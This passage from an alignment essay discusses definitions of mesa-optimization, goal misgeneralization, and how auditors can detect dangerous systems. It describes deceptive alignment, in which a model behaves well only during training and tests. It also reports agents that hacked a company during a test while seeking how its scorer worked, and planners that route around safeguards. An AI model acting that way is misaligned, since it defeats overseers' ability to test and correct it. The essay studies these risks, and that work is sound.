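Researchers had to trace individual channels and weights to show that the Sokoban network searches, and even then its objective remained unclear. Such work is essential for safety if the danger comes from the search, but it matters less if any system that competently pursues the wrong thing is dangerous, however it does so. Hubinger and colleagues built their 2019 argument around search, and critics soon argued that goal-like behaviour was enough.

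### Dennett's tree and the leaky abstraction

A tree behaves as if it is trying to soak up as much sun as it can. The reader who brought up the DQN in the discussion of the 2019 paper argued that this description has real predictive power, whether or not any search goes on inside the tree. The reader interpreted Dennett as saying that we are right to treat the tree as an agent whether the tree does the computation or evolution did. The reader made an exception for consciousness and for some "self-reflective" skills that would be hard to compute in advance.

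Knowing a system's mesa-objective may not predict its behaviour in new situations any better than knowing the goal it appears to pursue. A DQN will keep earning points as long as its value estimates stay accurate, even if it runs no search. A system that does search may still fail if it relies on an inaccurate learned model of its surroundings. Suppose an agent plans routes through a maze using a model that treats anything transparent as open space. If the maze has glass walls, the agent will pick a route that seems to reach the door and walk into the glass. Its mesa-objective is still to reach the door, but knowing this doesn't tell us where it will end up.

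Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, replied that describing basically any system as an agent with an objective is a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that fails when something it leaves out becomes important. If we know only that a system seems to optimize for X, we don't know why that description works, so we can't tell when it will fail. If we know that the system makes decisions by evaluating X internally, we can expect failures where this evaluation doesn't connect properly to the rest of the system. He agreed that a planner with a bad model will act in ways we wouldn't expect from its objective, but pointed out that the mechanistic view predicts this.

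The glass maze example supports his view. Someone who knows how the agent plans can predict that glass will cause trouble and new wallpaper won't, but only watching it reach doors gives no reason to single out glass.

The same reasoning applies to the tree. Suppose its shoots bend only toward blue light. An observer who thinks the tree wants light will wrongly expect it to lean toward a red lamp, a mistake that knowing the mechanism would prevent. But the tree runs no search, so the reply supports studying mechanisms more than it supports reserving the word "optimizer" for systems that search. Mikulik was not certain he was right. He thought the paper's later concerns basically carried over to coherent behavioral objectives, and he was mainly wary of dropping assumptions about internal structure before anyone had shown them to be unhelpful.

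### A network that goes for keys

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett argues that a system can competently pursue the wrong objective without doing any internal search. His example is a network that plays a game with keys and chests, in which going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward.

In a hypothetical maze game, opening a chest earns one point and uses up a key, and a player has time to reach ten objects. The training mazes have three keys and many chests, so a good player picks up every key and scores 3. The new mazes have ten keys and three chests. A player that wanted points would take three keys, open three chests and again score 3. The network takes all ten keys, runs out of time and scores 0. It still reaches keys as well as it did in training, and it does so without comparing routes.

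Barnett presents the network as a thought experiment and doesn't report training one. Mikulik thought the game was a promising demonstration, but he wasn't sure that collecting keys would be enough evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was too simple. He thought this behaviour would still demonstrate a failure of inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system's own objective match the base objective. The 2019 paper defines inner alignment only for mesa-optimizers, so he was already using the term more broadly.

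Another participant asked for a realistic example of a system that generalizes dangerously without being a mesa-optimizer. Barnett conceded that he hadn't adequately argued for this possibility. For the time being, he relied on the argument that people are dangerous but, he claimed, not mesa-optimizers. That claim is disputed, and the argument convinces only those who accept it.

### Stating the risk without search

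The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in the same discussion that the case for concern doesn't depend on how we define a mesa-optimizer. The risk, he said, is that a system's "capabilities might generalize without its objective generalizing", with the objective identified by taking the intentional stance. He also thought the narrow definition could lead researchers to the wrong remedy. If they assume that every risky system has an explicit objective, they may try to protect us by reading that objective from the weights, which won't work for a risky system without one.

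*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) develops this approach. It defines the problem without requiring reinforcement learning or the structural assumptions of Hubinger and colleagues. It gives several examples of the problem in practice, including one from few-shot learning, where a model learns a task from a handful of examples.

A comment on Barnett's post separates three levels of concern, from most general to most specific. At the first, a system generalizes badly in some arbitrary way. At the second, it generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to attribute to it a goal other than the base objective. At the third, it contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function. The commenter worried about the second level but thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worried about the third.

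Mikulik basically agreed. He was "happy to drop" the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and he considered it more important that a system's goals can differ from the reward that shaped it. But he didn't want to describe the problem only in the most general terms, because he expected solutions to come from a specific view of how agents work. Barnett preferred to describe the problem without any such theory until researchers understood it better, since they could end up looking for objectives that aren't there if the theory was wrong.

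A middle-level description can be informative even when no one has found internal search. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studied the messages and written reasoning of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. It concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked than for the answers themselves.

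Shah's formulation requires separating a system's capability from its objective. This is difficult because, when a system does badly in new conditions, we can always name some objective at which it did well. One such objective is to do exactly what the system did, but this predicts nothing. "It collects keys", by contrast, is short and predicts what the network will do in an untried maze. A behavioral definition therefore has to limit which objectives we can attribute, as the earlier attempts to measure agency did.

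### How likely is training to produce an optimizer?

On AXRP, Hubinger defended the mechanistic definition as a way to work out how likely training is to produce an optimizer. The loss rewards a model for its behavior on the training data, but many models can behave equally well there. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some kinds of solution, such as simple ones. To estimate whether those biases favor optimizers, we have to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. Hubinger said a behavioral definition wasn't necessarily wrong, but it made the likelihood of getting an optimizer very hard to estimate.

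In the small example of the adding network, a memorized table and the angle-based method can both be described as trying to give the right answer on the training pairs. The chance that training produces a network fitting this description is therefore just the chance that training succeeds. To predict which of the two training will produce, we can compare how large the weights have to be for each, as Nanda and colleagues did to explain why weight decay favors the angle-based method.

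Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects for behavior and that researchers know little about networks' internals, so it might be easier to predict that training will produce systems that behave as if they optimize the objective. Hubinger agreed that machine learning focuses on behavior, but he regarded this as a problem. He replied that a model with an internal objective and a collection of heuristics can produce the same results in training but may act very differently elsewhere.

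He expects training to produce searches because search is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues against this. With unlimited computation, a short program that searches for a good policy could replace a long program that specifies the policy in full. With a fixed budget, the search uses computation and memory that could have gone into running a better policy. The essay holds that gradient descent doesn't favor short programs nearly enough to make up for that loss, if it favors them at all.

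For example, suppose a network has to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by 113. Such a number exists for 57 remainders. A table has to store an answer for each of them, while a search needs only a short rule for squaring each candidate and checking its remainder. But in ten steps, a search that counts up from 0 can find answers for only 10 of the 57 remainders, while the table needs one step for any of them.

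The essay's argument leaves open that gradient descent might favor control processes, which act without comparing complete options, or other forms of goal-directed behavior. If the essay is right, a network that competently pursues the wrong thing is more likely to resemble Barnett's key collector than a planner, and a definition that requires search will exclude it. If Hubinger is right, that narrow definition covers the networks that generalize best. Neither side could state its view without a mechanistic concept of search, which is a reason to have one, but the disagreement doesn't settle whether the word "optimizer" should apply only to systems that search.

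### Two networks that behave alike

Hubinger's main example closely resembles the maze with red doors. A model learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the end, and its developers then put it in larger mazes, where the arrow is at a random place in the middle. We can't tell from its behavior in training whether it will go to the end or to the arrow.

A model that turned toward green arrows by reflex could make the same mistake, so the example doesn't show that the model has to search. Grokking also involves no search, yet it changed how the adding network handled new pairs without changing its answers to the training pairs.

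Search makes a difference when a system meets a new obstacle. If someone closes the usual corridor, a planner can compare the remaining routes, while a model that turns toward the arrow by reflex may get stuck against a wall. A planner with the wrong objective can therefore stay competent in more situations, and it may find a way around a safeguard it never encountered in training.

The strongest case for looking inside a model is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Suppose a model's goal is to reach green arrows, but it detects that it is in training and predicts that training will change it unless it goes to the end of the maze. It can then go to the end during training and to the arrows after release. More tests of the same kind won't expose it, because it behaves well in order to pass them. A simple reflex wouldn't produce this pattern, since it would send the model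 toward arrows in training too. To avoid the arrows during training, the model has to work out what would happen if it went to them, which is much closer to planning than anything the key collector does.

One reader suggested that deception was a good reason to distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective. Mikulik answered that deception alone might not justify the distinction, because playing along for a while and then defecting is also consistent with a behavioral objective, such as making as many paperclips as possible. This is true if the behavioral objective covers everything the system will ever do, but anyone who knew all that would already know whether the system was safe. If the objective is instead inferred from a limited set of tests, many different objectives will fit the results.

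Filan asked why developers couldn't avoid the problem by continuing to train a model on the situations it meets after release. Hubinger replied that each new situation is still a small deployment, because the model acts before training can correct it. Continued training therefore helps only if people can recover from the model's first mistake.

### Does search lead to a coherent objective?

Hubinger and colleagues qualify their focus on search in a footnote. They write that their underlying worry is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". They assume, and consider it reasonable to assume, that a system that searches has enough structure to expect a coherent objective. But they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

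The key collector suggests that internal search isn't necessary, since "collect keys" describes the network's behaviour in many different mazes. We can also imagine a search without a coherent objective. Suppose a delivery program compares every route, but picks the shortest in one district and the one with the most left turns in the next. It searches each time, but its choices don't consistently lead toward any one outcome. We could combine its rules into one objective that depends on the district, but the more exceptions we added, the closer we would come to listing what the program does.

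Hubinger's later terminology distinguishes two goals for developers, making the mesa-objective match the training objective and making the behavioral objective match it. According to *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, he makes a related assumption that achieving the first will achieve the second, because he thinks the most important catastrophes would come from systems with the wrong objectives. People who focus on generalization rely less on this assumption, so they also have to consider systems whose harmful behavior doesn't come from an internal objective.

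Some warnings about advanced AI refer to internal goals without making search the central idea. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that future systems could learn "internally-represented goals" that generalize beyond the data used to fine-tune them. An auditor could look for such a representation even if she couldn't recognize the candidates in a search. She would still have to show that the representation affected what the system did.

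### What each definition offers an auditor

A narrow AI service does one limited job, such as adding numbers, sorting mail or planning deliveries. An auditor hardly needs either definition for the adding network, because she can test it on every input. Most services have too many possible inputs for this. A service that accepts 20-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible inputs, so she has to predict its behavior from a tiny sample.

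She might use a loose or a strict behavioral definition. The loose one covers any service that she can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. The strict one covers only services that competently pursue an unintended goal when she changes the conditions. The table compares both with the mechanistic definition.

| Service | Loose behavioral definition | Strict behavioral definition | Mechanistic definition |
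|---|---|---|---|
| Adding network | False alarm | Correctly cleared | Correctly cleared |
| Delivery planner with the intended objective | False alarm | Correctly cleared | False alarm |
| Network that collects keys by reflex | Caught | Caught, if a test has spare keys | Missed |
| Planner that goes for red objects | Caught | Caught, if a test has red objects that aren't doors | Caught |
| Planner that behaves well only during tests | Caught | Missed | Caught |

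The loose definition covers nearly every service that works, which is why it covers every dangerous one. Suppose an auditor has 300 services, one of them dangerous, and time to study ten closely. If the definition covers all 300, she has about a 3% chance of studying the dangerous one. Suppose a mechanistic check then narrows the list to the 20 services that search. Her chance rises to 50% if the dangerous service is a planner, but falls to zero if it works like the key collector, because the check would exclude it.

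The table favours the mechanistic definition because it assumes that the auditor can recognize a search, which is hard even in a small network. She may also find harmless searches, such as one that fits a line to the examples in a network's input. Calling these false alarms is a little harsh, since finding a search is useful even when its objective is harmless. As Mikulik's reply suggests, she then knows to check how the service scores its options and whether it predicts their results correctly.

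The strict behavioral definition is easier to apply because she doesn't have to inspect the network's internals, but she does have to think of the right test. For the key collector, she has to suspect that the network has learned to value keys, then build a maze with more keys than chests. Suppose a mail service learned from messages in which angry customers always had urgent problems. She would have to test it on messages from polite customers with urgent problems and angry customers without them. If the service still put the angry messages first, she would have found the fault without knowing whether it searches.

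How much a miss matters depends on what the service can do. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* argues that an AI system would probably have to acquire power, resources or intelligence before it could cause a catastrophe. The adding network can't acquire any of these, and a mail service that only sorts messages can't do much either. People can review the results of such services after release and correct most mistakes. If a service can spend money, run code or give instructions to other systems, some of its mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the auditor has more reason to look inside it, even if it has passed every test she could think of.
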